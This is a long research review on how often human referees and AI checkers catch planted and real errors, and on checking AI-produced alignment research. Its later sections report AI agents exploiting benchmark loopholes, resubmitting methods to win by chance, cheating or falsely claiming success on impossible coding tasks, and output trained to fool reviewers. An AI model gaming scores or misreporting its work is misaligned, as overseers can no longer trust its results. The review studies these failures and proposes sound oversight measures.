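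That count is probably far too low. Zhao and colleagues estimated that journal articles added about 8,140 fake references to the same archive, PubMed Central, in August 2025 alone. The two methods differ, but the gap is probably mainly because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which a reference to a non-existent article would usually lack. They did not measure what share of fake references their method caught.

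All this is strong evidence that reviewers rarely check references, but not that the papers' findings are wrong. The NeurIPS board suggested that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference, in which case the experiment could be sound. Of the affected biomedical papers, 91% had only one or two fake references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz said that a correction may be enough when the fake references are incidental to the findings. He would retract papers that depend on them, such as one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fake.

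Fake references may still be a useful warning sign. Zhao and colleagues found them 4.5 times as often in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators don't systematically check references, so the rejected manuscripts probably had other faults too. But searching for missing titles won't catch a real reference that doesn't support the claim it's cited for. The ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased references are the bigger problem.

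### Why AI-written papers may be harder to judge

Clear, polished writing used to take time and some understanding of the subject, so reviewers could treat it as a rough sign of care. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether they still can. More complex writing went with higher review scores among papers written without AI help and with lower scores among AI-assisted papers. Complex writing is therefore no longer a reliable sign of quality, but the lower scores suggest that reviewers often weren't misled by it.

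*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports a different pattern for ICLR submissions. Before ChatGPT, papers that were easier to read were slightly more likely to be accepted. In 2024 and 2025, papers did better if they combined short sentences with a somewhat difficult, professional tone. Writing style was also more strongly related to acceptance in those years than before. Both studies report correlations, and neither shows that polished prose causes reviewers to overlook errors.

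The FARS reviewers, who knew that AI had written the papers, seem to have given little weight to the quality of the writing. They scored presentation higher than soundness or contribution, but presentation scores were the weakest predictor of their overall ratings. Reviewers who don't know that AI wrote a paper may be more trusting.

AI systems may also make errors that reviewers haven't learned to expect. A referee knows to ask about small samples or missing comparisons, but normally assumes that the authors ran the experiment they describe. Studies of FARS and by Luo and colleagues show that this assumption is sometimes wrong for AI-written papers. The mismatches in *SciCoQA* and the invented trials that Carlisle found show that it is sometimes wrong for human-written papers too, so the difference may be in how often this happens.

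None of these studies tested whether reviewers miss unfamiliar errors more often than familiar ones. To find out, researchers could plant both kinds of error in the same papers and tell only some reviewers that AI wrote the papers.

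## Tests of AI checkers against human reviewers

In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 AI models the *BMJ* manuscripts that 607 human referees had reviewed about two decades earlier. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the models found 53% to 96% of the planted errors, while the referees had found about 27%. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript, and the referees just under two hours. Because both groups reviewed the same manuscripts, this is the most direct comparison of AI checkers and people so far.

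The best model found far more errors than the referees did. If each referee independently found 27% of the errors, it would take ten of them to find 96% (1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.96). Real referees tend to miss the same errors, so it would take more than ten.

The models might have seen these manuscripts, or articles about them, during training. To reduce that risk, Rust's team also used trial reports published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did slightly better on the newer reports, finding up to 99% of the errors, so it probably didn't just remember the answers. It may still have known which types of error to look for, because they are common in clinical trials. The human reviewers' 27% comes only from the old manuscripts, so it should be compared with the model's 96% on those manuscripts, not its 99% on the newer reports.

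*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) used two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, to score the reviews against a fixed answer key. Anthropic made both judges and the top-scoring model, so the judges might score reviews written in a familiar style more generously. But deciding whether a review mentions a particular error is a narrow task, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a rival company's model, also scored 94%.

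The referees probably noticed more errors than they wrote down, but even with an adjustment as generous as the earlier one for the migraine experiment, they would still do worse than the weakest of the 15 models. The larger uncertainty is how many of the models' other criticisms were false alarms.

### Checkers for AI-written policy papers

AI checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a project in which AI wrote 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026. The papers studied the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, and checking them all by hand would have cost too much. The researchers therefore drew up a list of error types, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and measured how many of these errors AI checkers could detect.

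About eighteen months earlier, the first models trained to reason step by step had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure is for papers with a single error, and detection fell when a paper contained more than one. This is surprising given Rust's results, in which the best model found nearly all of the errors even though the *BMJ* manuscripts contained 14 each. Those errors may have been easier to find, or the newest models may handle several errors at once better. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had not yet tested all of the newest models on papers with two errors.

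They also measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% detection rate has no matching figure for false alarms. They do not claim that their list of error types is complete.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the checkers' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to use for deciding when a person no longer needs to look. Suppose a checker rates each of 100 papers as 95% likely to be sound. If its scores are well calibrated, about five of the papers contain an error, and an editor can decide whether that risk is acceptable. If 20 contain an error, an editor who skips reviewing all 100 takes a much larger risk than the scores suggest.

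### Lower detection rates in other tests

Several other tests from 2026 produced much lower scores. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw suited to the field in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

Hamroun also had the models review the original articles, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. He sees this as a sign that the models are too harsh on sound work. But a request for major revision isn't necessarily a false alarm, since leading journals often request one before publishing a paper, and published papers still contain errors. The differences between models are more worrying. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, while another did so for all of them, so the second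 model's verdicts couldn't help an editor choose between papers.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, showed how much the prompt and the type of error affect how well AI finds errors. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including mathematics, genomics and econometrics. GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper in two ways. In one, it received the whole paper with a single prompt. In the other, it used OpenAIReview, a free program that had it read one passage at a time, with a checklist and a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims.

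| Type of planted error | Example | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment or analysis | Cause and effect reversed | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | A theoretical result stated wrongly | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning | A circular argument | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula | A flipped sign | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The passage-by-passage method raised detection by about 12 percentage points with the same model. It helped least with small changes to formulas, probably because a reader can find those without remembering the rest of the paper.

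A commercial tool, Reviewer3, found 26.5% of the errors in the same test. It makes a few high-priority comments per paper, while OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 makes an average of 19. A tool like Reviewer3 may be useful to an author with little time, but it will leave most errors unreported.

The main results look contradictory side by side:

| Test | Planted errors | Highest detection rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
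| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | One listed error per policy paper | 99% | Codex 5.6 Sol |
| Rust's team, *BMJ* manuscripts | Common faults in clinical trials | 96% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types, in eight fields | 71.6% | GPT-5.5 |
| Litvak | Altered and deleted passages in psychology papers | 71% | GPT-5.5 |
| Hamroun | One flaw per paper, suited to its field | 60.5% | Best of four |

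Part of the gap exists because the models at the top of the table are newer than GPT-5.5, which Litvak ran in June 2026. Earlier benchmarks, such as the one Xi and colleagues published in 2025, are now useful mainly as a record of where the field started.

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because Hamroun published in October and described his four models as current. The flaws in his test may have been harder to find. Faulty randomisation in a clinical trial is a textbook error, but spotting a flaw in a specialised biology experiment may require knowledge that few people or models have. Similarly, human reviewers in the security experiments found the familiar SQL injection far more often than the unchecked number. Differences in prompts may also matter. None of these researchers ran the same models and prompts on one another's papers, so their results can't show how much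 each factor contributes.

A laboratory choosing a checker would therefore need to plant errors in papers like its own and test whether the exact model and prompt it plans to use can find them.

### Problems with the tests themselves

These tests often use AI for most steps, which could make the checkers look better or worse than they are. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, one model wrote the errors, another filtered out bad ones, and the first then judged whether the checkers had found the rest. Models may write and look for similar kinds of errors, so an AI checker might find AI-written errors unusually easy to detect. The benchmark *SciReview* avoids this problem by having experts in each field plant plausible conceptual errors.

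Faulty planted errors can instead make a checker's score too low. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors at all and 5 to be ambiguous. A good checker would have no reason to report some of the last seven. If the same share of the whole set were invalid or ambiguous, and the checker that scored 71.6% reported none of those, it would have found about 87% of the valid errors. This is an upper estimate, because the checker probably did report some of the doubtful ones. The problems were concentrated in a few subtypes, including changes to numbers in formulas, which may partly explain the low scores on formulas.

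Litvak planned his test with an AI model and didn't check all 100 errors by hand. His AI judge matched comments to errors too crudely at first, and he had to revise it. He published all the papers, errors and reviews so that others can find mistakes in the test, but this means future models may train on the answers.

### Errors that every model misses

A laboratory could run several models on each paper and combine their findings. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models using OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, about 12 points more than the best one alone. That is a worthwhile gain, but it is much smaller than independence would predict. The six models' separate detection rates were 71.6%, 68.1%, 55.8%, 52.6%, 45.4% and 33.0%. If they had missed errors independently, the share missed by all six would have been

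0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.7%

The actual share was 16.7%, about 24 times as much. Some of those errors may have been invalid, and models should not report invalid errors. In the hand check, 17.5% of the sample was invalid or ambiguous, so such errors could explain much of the gap.

Litvak's results are better evidence of a real blind spot, because all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak connects this with an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted text even when given both the original and shortened documents. Adding more models of the same kind may therefore do little to catch omissions. A checklist of specific questions, which helped inexperienced reviewers notice missing information, might also help models, but none of these tests measured that.

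AI reviewers also make the same criticisms as one another more often than people do. In another comparison from 2026, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms by human and AI reviewers. The criticisms of two different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. A second AI reviewer will therefore usually add fewer new points than a second person, although some overlap is fine because two competent checkers should both notice an obvious error.

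In that comparison, an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were accurate, important and well supported, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the issues came only from the AI reviewers. However, the AI reviewers had 16 recurring weaknesses that the humans did not share, including limited knowledge of specialised subfields, trouble keeping track of several long files and a tendency to overstate minor issues.

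Human and AI reviewers also tend to comment on different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared three AI systems with the official human reviewers of 70 machine-learning papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether the work was new or worth doing. The AI systems wrote about two thirds of the comments on experiments and mathematics. An organisation that replaced its human reviewers with AI systems could get more reports of technical errors but fewer objections to the research question.

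### Which reviews editors prefer

Some researchers have asked people or models to choose the better review instead of counting errors. King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had considered unusually good. The comparison covered 124 papers, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) reports that an AI judge also usually preferred the AI reviews.

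Heng Li, who writes about peer review in the life sciences, objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that the AI judge may favour reviews that resemble its own thinking. He also doubts that the editors could judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as an author or referee would.

The second objection seems more serious for error detection. A false criticism can look convincing to someone who hasn't checked the paper, and an editor who doesn't know about a fatal flaw can't notice that a review missed it. As described earlier, people also gave higher scores to reviews that researchers had merely made longer, so AI reviews that look thorough may have an unfair advantage.

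Other comparisons of AI and human reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite one in which two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. Li mentions a study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors know their papers best, but they may prefer whichever review would mean less work for them.

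Li mainly worries that authors must answer every comment, and he describes an AI review with more than 30 points on one paper. He accepts that AI is good at finding errors, but says that Rust's experiment has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. That is a good reason not to hand over editorial decisions to AI, but a weaker objection when the review is meant to find errors.

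### Bugs in real software

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used real bugs from 98 open-source projects instead of planted errors. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the bugs before the projects accepted the code changes, and people found the other 500 only afterwards. The AI reviewers saw the unfixed version of each change and were not told that it contained a bug.

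The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second in its five highest-ranked comments, an average of 71.9%. It cost about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. Three AI judges decided by majority whether a comment matched the known bug, and they agreed almost perfectly with people on a sample of 40 reviews. This supports using AI judges in similar tests, including Rust's.

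The human reviewers scored 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs that people had missed. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered, so it can't show that the AI is a better reviewer overall. The results do show that the AI would have caught many of the bugs that people missed, and that it missed about a fifth of those that people caught.

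Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best model together would find 82.1% of the bugs. The calculation adds the 500 bugs that people caught to 64.2% of the other 500, which gives 821 of 1,000. It assumes that reviewers would still catch everything they caught before and would accept every correct comment from the AI. Nobody tested this with reviewers and the AI working together.

The AI models' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on code from a large company. One reason is that only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaved when it ran. The models could have run the code to investigate but seldom did. Claude Opus 5, for example, ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. Comments in the code or descriptions of the change also misled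 some models.

The AI was also worse at catching bugs in changes labelled as bug fixes. After adjustment for other differences, its odds of catching a bug in them were about half as high as in changes that added features. Yang and colleagues suggest that the AI focuses on whether the fix works and less on new problems it might cause. In Chromium OS, by contrast, human reviewers were much more likely to catch a security defect when the author had labelled the change as a fix. The two studies covered different kinds of bug, but they give some reason to think that people and AI won't always fail on the same changes.

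### People working with AI checkers

Few experiments have tested whether a person with an AI assistant catches more errors than either alone. Their results are less encouraging than we would expect if people and AI systems miss different errors. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers checked code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor issues but no more severe ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned, which may have left less attention for the rest of the code.

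A small medical test also found no clear benefit. Olsson (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials*, had two second-year medical students assess 12 trials with a standard checklist, once with GPT-4o's help and once without it, a month apart. Two specialists then scored the assessments without knowing how the students had produced them. The assistance made no statistically significant difference to correctness, completeness or overall quality, although the students said it saved them time. With two students and an old model, the test could easily have missed a real improvement, and its results are weak evidence about experts using the models of late 2026.

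The number of comments may be part of the problem. The best system in Litvak's test made about 51 comments per paper. Spending two minutes on each would take an hour and 42 minutes, almost as long as the *BMJ* referees spent on the whole review. Ranking the comments helps, at least for code. When a model in the test by Yang and colleagues found the known bug, the bug was among its first three comments 89% of the time.

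People also have to decide which comments to believe. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and studied how its users, probably mostly researchers, responded to 27,587 comments on 1,100 papers. The users voted on only 690 comments, approving 407 and rejecting 283. An AI model then classified the rejected comments by the likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample of its answers:

| Reason for rejection | Comments | Share |
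|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the user dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| Error in converting the file to text | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

More than a fifth of the rejected comments were therefore correct, although some were minor. The share of all correct comments that users dismissed is unknown, because nobody checked how many of the approved comments were correct or why users ignored the other 97.5%. Users might also have approved some false alarms because they sounded plausible, which would be more dangerous than rejecting correct comments if users then changed something that was right.

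People can lose much of the benefit of a better checker by wrongly dismissing its comments. In an invented example, if a checker finds 90% of the errors in a set of papers and people dismiss one in five of its correct comments, they will act on only 72% of the errors. Reviewing the comments more carefully could raise this to at most 90%. To find the remaining errors, someone has to read the papers without relying on the checker's comments.

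## What the record implies for checking AI-produced safety research

People were arguing about whether anyone would be able to check AI-produced safety research years before AI systems could produce much of it. The argument is mostly about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that judging research is generally easier than producing it, so people could leave most of the production to AI and concentrate on evaluation. He gave the everyday examples of a football fan who can see who is winning without being able to play, and a shopper who can compare phones without being able to build one. He estimated that a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on 77%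 of their decisions. He added that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because whoever solves alignment won't be able to convince anyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that people make regular, predictable errors when they rate an AI's output, and that they can't inspect the output of a system smarter than they are and tell whether its consequences will be good. The second claim is about future systems, so studies of referees can't refute it.

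The NeurIPS figure is weaker support for Leike's principle than it looks, because the committees agreed not much more often than chance, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Planted errors are a more direct test, and referees found only about 30% of the major ones. Refereeing takes little time partly because referees check so little. The economics replication teams found errors that referees had missed, but they had the data and code and spent an average of 13 days per paper, which is still far less time than it takes to write one. Leike's principle therefore holds for this kind of work, but only if judging a paper means spending days with its data and code rather than a few hours with the manuscript.

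Aaron Scher argues in *Note on something from the superalignment section* that people who feel confident about judging papers may be remembering terrible ones they rightly dismissed, but checking alignment research also requires telling acceptable papers from good ones. The refereeing experiments support him, since most referees rejected manuscripts full of errors but would probably have missed a single error.

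### Experiments with measurable results

How well people can check AI-produced safety research may depend on the type of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three types: work that aims to improve a number, ordinary science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about the first two because experiments and mathematics can expose mistakes. Two projects at Anthropic have since tested AI systems as researchers on problems with a numerical score.

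*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine AI agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

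The team, which included Leike, reported that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have. But the agents also raised their scores in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of mathematics problems, they chose the most common answer because it was often right. On a coding set, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both tricks gave correct answers without solving the research problem, and when the team closed one loophole, the agents found others.

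Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing such ideas on entirely new datasets. They took two ideas that had worked on conversations and tried them on mathematics and coding. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. They also tried a leading idea on a production model, but it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they implemented it badly, but a high score on the original test was not enough to show that an idea would be useful elsewhere.

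Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, faced a much larger checking problem. Their agents proposed 1,601 training methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs). People could not rerun them all, so the researchers automated most of the checking:

- Before training a model, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the results.
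- One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions for training. Another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description.
- A separate program scored the trained model and disqualified methods that damaged its general abilities.
- The researchers also tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. That test matters because the best of many scores is usually partly luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison of the agents with human researchers. The agents beat the humans' best ideas on all seven behaviours compared, but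 the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors recognised. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so it could have overlooked the same kinds of problem in all three roles.

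These checks address several weaknesses of ordinary refereeing, including undisclosed changes to the study plan and code that doesn't match the paper. They can't establish that a benchmark for deception measures what people care about. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as proxies for how a model will behave in use.

### Arguments and forecasts about future systems

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people are most likely to miss errors when deciding what such results imply about the next, more capable model. They describe some research tasks as having no clear standard of success and being subject to systematic flaws in human judgement. Their main examples are deciding how much a test on today's models reveals about future ones, and combining many uncertain findings into one estimate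 of risk.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a mistake in a safety assessment may go unnoticed until after a developer has released a dangerous system.

Carlsmith also has doubts about conceptual work, because he thinks people have been much worse at reaching agreement in philosophy and futurism than in the sciences. He notes that researchers already disagree about which alignment research is good. Leike likewise wrote that the field largely disagrees about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work.

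None of the planted-error experiments in the earlier sections used conceptual arguments about AI, so nobody knows what share of the flaws in such arguments people catch. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging. Mathematicians split over short proofs because they disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, and an argument about future AI leaves out far more. Forecasters predicted the results of replications fairly well, but those predictions could be checked within a few years, and there is no result yet against which to check a forecast about a system nobody has built.

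Researchers could still plant invalid steps in conceptual papers and see who finds them. That would measure how well people follow an argument, but not how well they spot false premises. Until there is better evidence, a developer has good reason to use conceptual reports from AI as suggestions for what to test, and not to count a reviewer's approval as evidence that a system is safe.

### Volume, shared errors and pressure to convince

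Even for experimental work, the detection rates in human studies may not apply to AI-produced research, partly because of its volume. Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding computing for experiments, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. A six-hour human review would therefore cost as much as 225 hours of AI research. A laboratory that wanted a person to read everything would spend most of its budget on review, and its reviewers would be under pressure to hurry.

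Another reason is that reports from one model are likely to share mistakes. Chen and colleagues' agents could choose their own approach, but 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach has a hidden weakness, nearly all the methods have it.

Shared mistakes matter most when a developer combines evidence from several reports. Suppose, for illustration, that ten reports conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, which would make them all wrong, and other mistakes account for the rest of each report's 20%, that chance rises to about one in ten. A reviewer who reads the reports one at a time could correctly estimate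 each report's chance of being wrong and still badly underestimate the chance that they all are.

A model's tendency to repeat mistakes also has an advantage for checkers. Once a person finds a mistake in one report, an AI checker can search all of the model's other reports for it. Human authors' mistakes are more varied, so finding one helps less with the next paper.

The third reason is that developers often train models by rewarding output that a person or another model rates highly. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the errors that remain after this training will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's essays, gives this as the main objection to his plan, because rewarding research that looks promising also rewards research that fools the reviewer.

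An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model writes 200 flawed reports. Half contain a wrong number, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and half rely on a false assumption, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 45% overall. They approve 20 of the reports with a wrong number and 90 of those with a false assumption. If training on the approved reports leads the model to make errors in those proportions, reviewers will catch only

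(20 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.1) / 110 ≈ 23%

of the next batch, although they are as careful as before and the model has no intention of misleading anyone. Repeating the process would lower the rate further. An AI author that deliberately tried to deceive its reviewers would make past detection rates an even worse guide.

Nobody has measured how strong this effect is in real safety research, but models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, and an impossible task is easier to check than subtle research.

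### Testing whether people understand the work

Reviewers can't catch much in work they don't read or understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) measured how closely people review code in open-source AI projects and proposed a way to make reviewers keep up. The study covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. It compared early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the period up to June 2026.

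Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed at all fell much less. It stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use, but fell from about 50% to below 30% for accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes per quarter.

The lower comment rates may reflect a similar amount of attention spread over much more code, rather than lazier reviewers. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.46 gives 1.3, so the number of comments per contributor may even have risen, though this calculation is rough because it combines a median with a rate for the whole sample. Comment counts also don't measure how carefully someone read the code, and open-source projects may differ from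 the leading AI companies.

The proposed remedy resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal work choose an important contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice. The contributors must explain the design, the code and their decisions, and show that they know the results. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone can explain each important part.

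The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution until its staff show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything and could force the company to withdraw earlier releases. Staff can appeal, and a bad result must not count against them in performance reviews, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

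Auditors would examine only a sample. If they choose contributions at random and a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, they need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, they would need about 35 audits instead of 17 when a quarter would fail.

No company has tried these audits. The proposed pilot would include at least 22 audits and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time. According to the proposal, auditors who depend on the company for income or access might judge it leniently, staff might cram before the meeting, and competition might lead companies to weaken the rules.

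The audits have a further limit for safety research. Under the grading rules, auditors should point out an error of scientific judgement but not count it as a failure of comprehension, so a team could pass by clearly explaining a badly designed experiment. Contributors also don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which is often what a safety report makes claims about. The audits would show whether anyone understands the work well enough to notice errors, but someone would still have to look for them.

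### Where human hours do the most good

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI-written reports, of which 300 have a serious flaw. An AI checker flags 285 of the flawed reports, a detection rate of 95%, which the best checkers have reached in some tests. It also flags 140 of the 700 sound ones. People then examine the 425 flagged reports and correctly clear all 140 sound ones, but they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the true flags. (All of these inputs are invented.)

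The wrong dismissals return 57 flawed reports to the pile, while the checker missed only 15. Together, 72 of the 772 reports that pass are flawed, or about 9%. That is much better than the original 30%, but people's mistakes now account for almost four fifths of the flawed reports that get through. In general, if the checker detects a share d of the flawed reports and people wrongly dismiss a share m of the true flags, the share of flawed reports that pass is

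1 − d(1 − m)

or 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%. Raising the checker's detection rate from 95% to 99% would stop only about 10 more flawed reports, because people would still dismiss a fifth of the new flags. Halving the rate of wrong dismissals would stop about 28 more.

The same example shows how much a human reader can expect to find in each group of reports. The last column assumes that the reader recognises 80% of the flawed ones:

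| Reports | Flawed | Flawed reports caught per 100 read |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 285 of 425 (67%) | 54 |
| Flagged, then dismissed by a first reader | 57 of 197 (29%) | 23 |
| Never flagged | 15 of 575 (3%) | 2 |

The laboratory should therefore first give people enough time to judge the flags, then have someone else reread the dismissed ones. The second reader will catch fewer than 23 per 100 if they tend to dismiss flags for the same reasons as the first. For unflagged reports, even 2 per 100 is optimistic, because no flag shows the reader where to look.

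Random deep audits of the unflagged reports are still worth doing because the laboratory doesn't know that the checker finds 95% of the flaws. It may have measured that rate on planted errors that were easier to find than real ones. If the true rate is 60%, the checker has missed 120 flawed reports, which make up 18% of the unflagged reports instead of 3%. A hundred audits would then include about 18 flawed reports instead of about 3, a difference that even imperfect auditors would probably notice. The laboratory has to choose the reports at random because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that checkers' own confidence scores are a poor guide to which papers people can safely skip.

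The laboratory can use planted errors to test the people who review the checker's flags, as well as the checker itself. It could mix 50 flags that it knows to be correct in with the others and count how many of the 50 the reviewers dismiss. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of correct flags in general, the count will usually be between about 4 and 16, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The planted errors should resemble ones that auditors have found in the model's own reports, because an AI may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to plant. The laboratory should also keep some of its tests out of the model's training, or the model may learn to pass them without becoming more reliable.

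Requiring code, data and logs with every report takes little human time and helps at every stage. In the test by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor detected far more flaws with the code and logs than without them. The system that runs the experiments should save the logs automatically where the AI researcher can't edit them. Wen and colleagues stored theirs outside the agents' workspaces so the agents couldn't delete them by accident. When a safety claim is a theorem, a machine-checked proof saves even more time.

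Bounties are less suitable for checking all 1,000 reports in the example. They would bring in more claims of errors, many of them written by AI, and judging such claims is already the weak point. Bounties make more sense for the few reports on which a release decision depends, where a laboratory can pay outsiders for days of work, as the ERROR programme does, and check their findings carefully. People should choose those reports themselves, because if an AI picked the ten that matter most, somebody would have to check that choice too.
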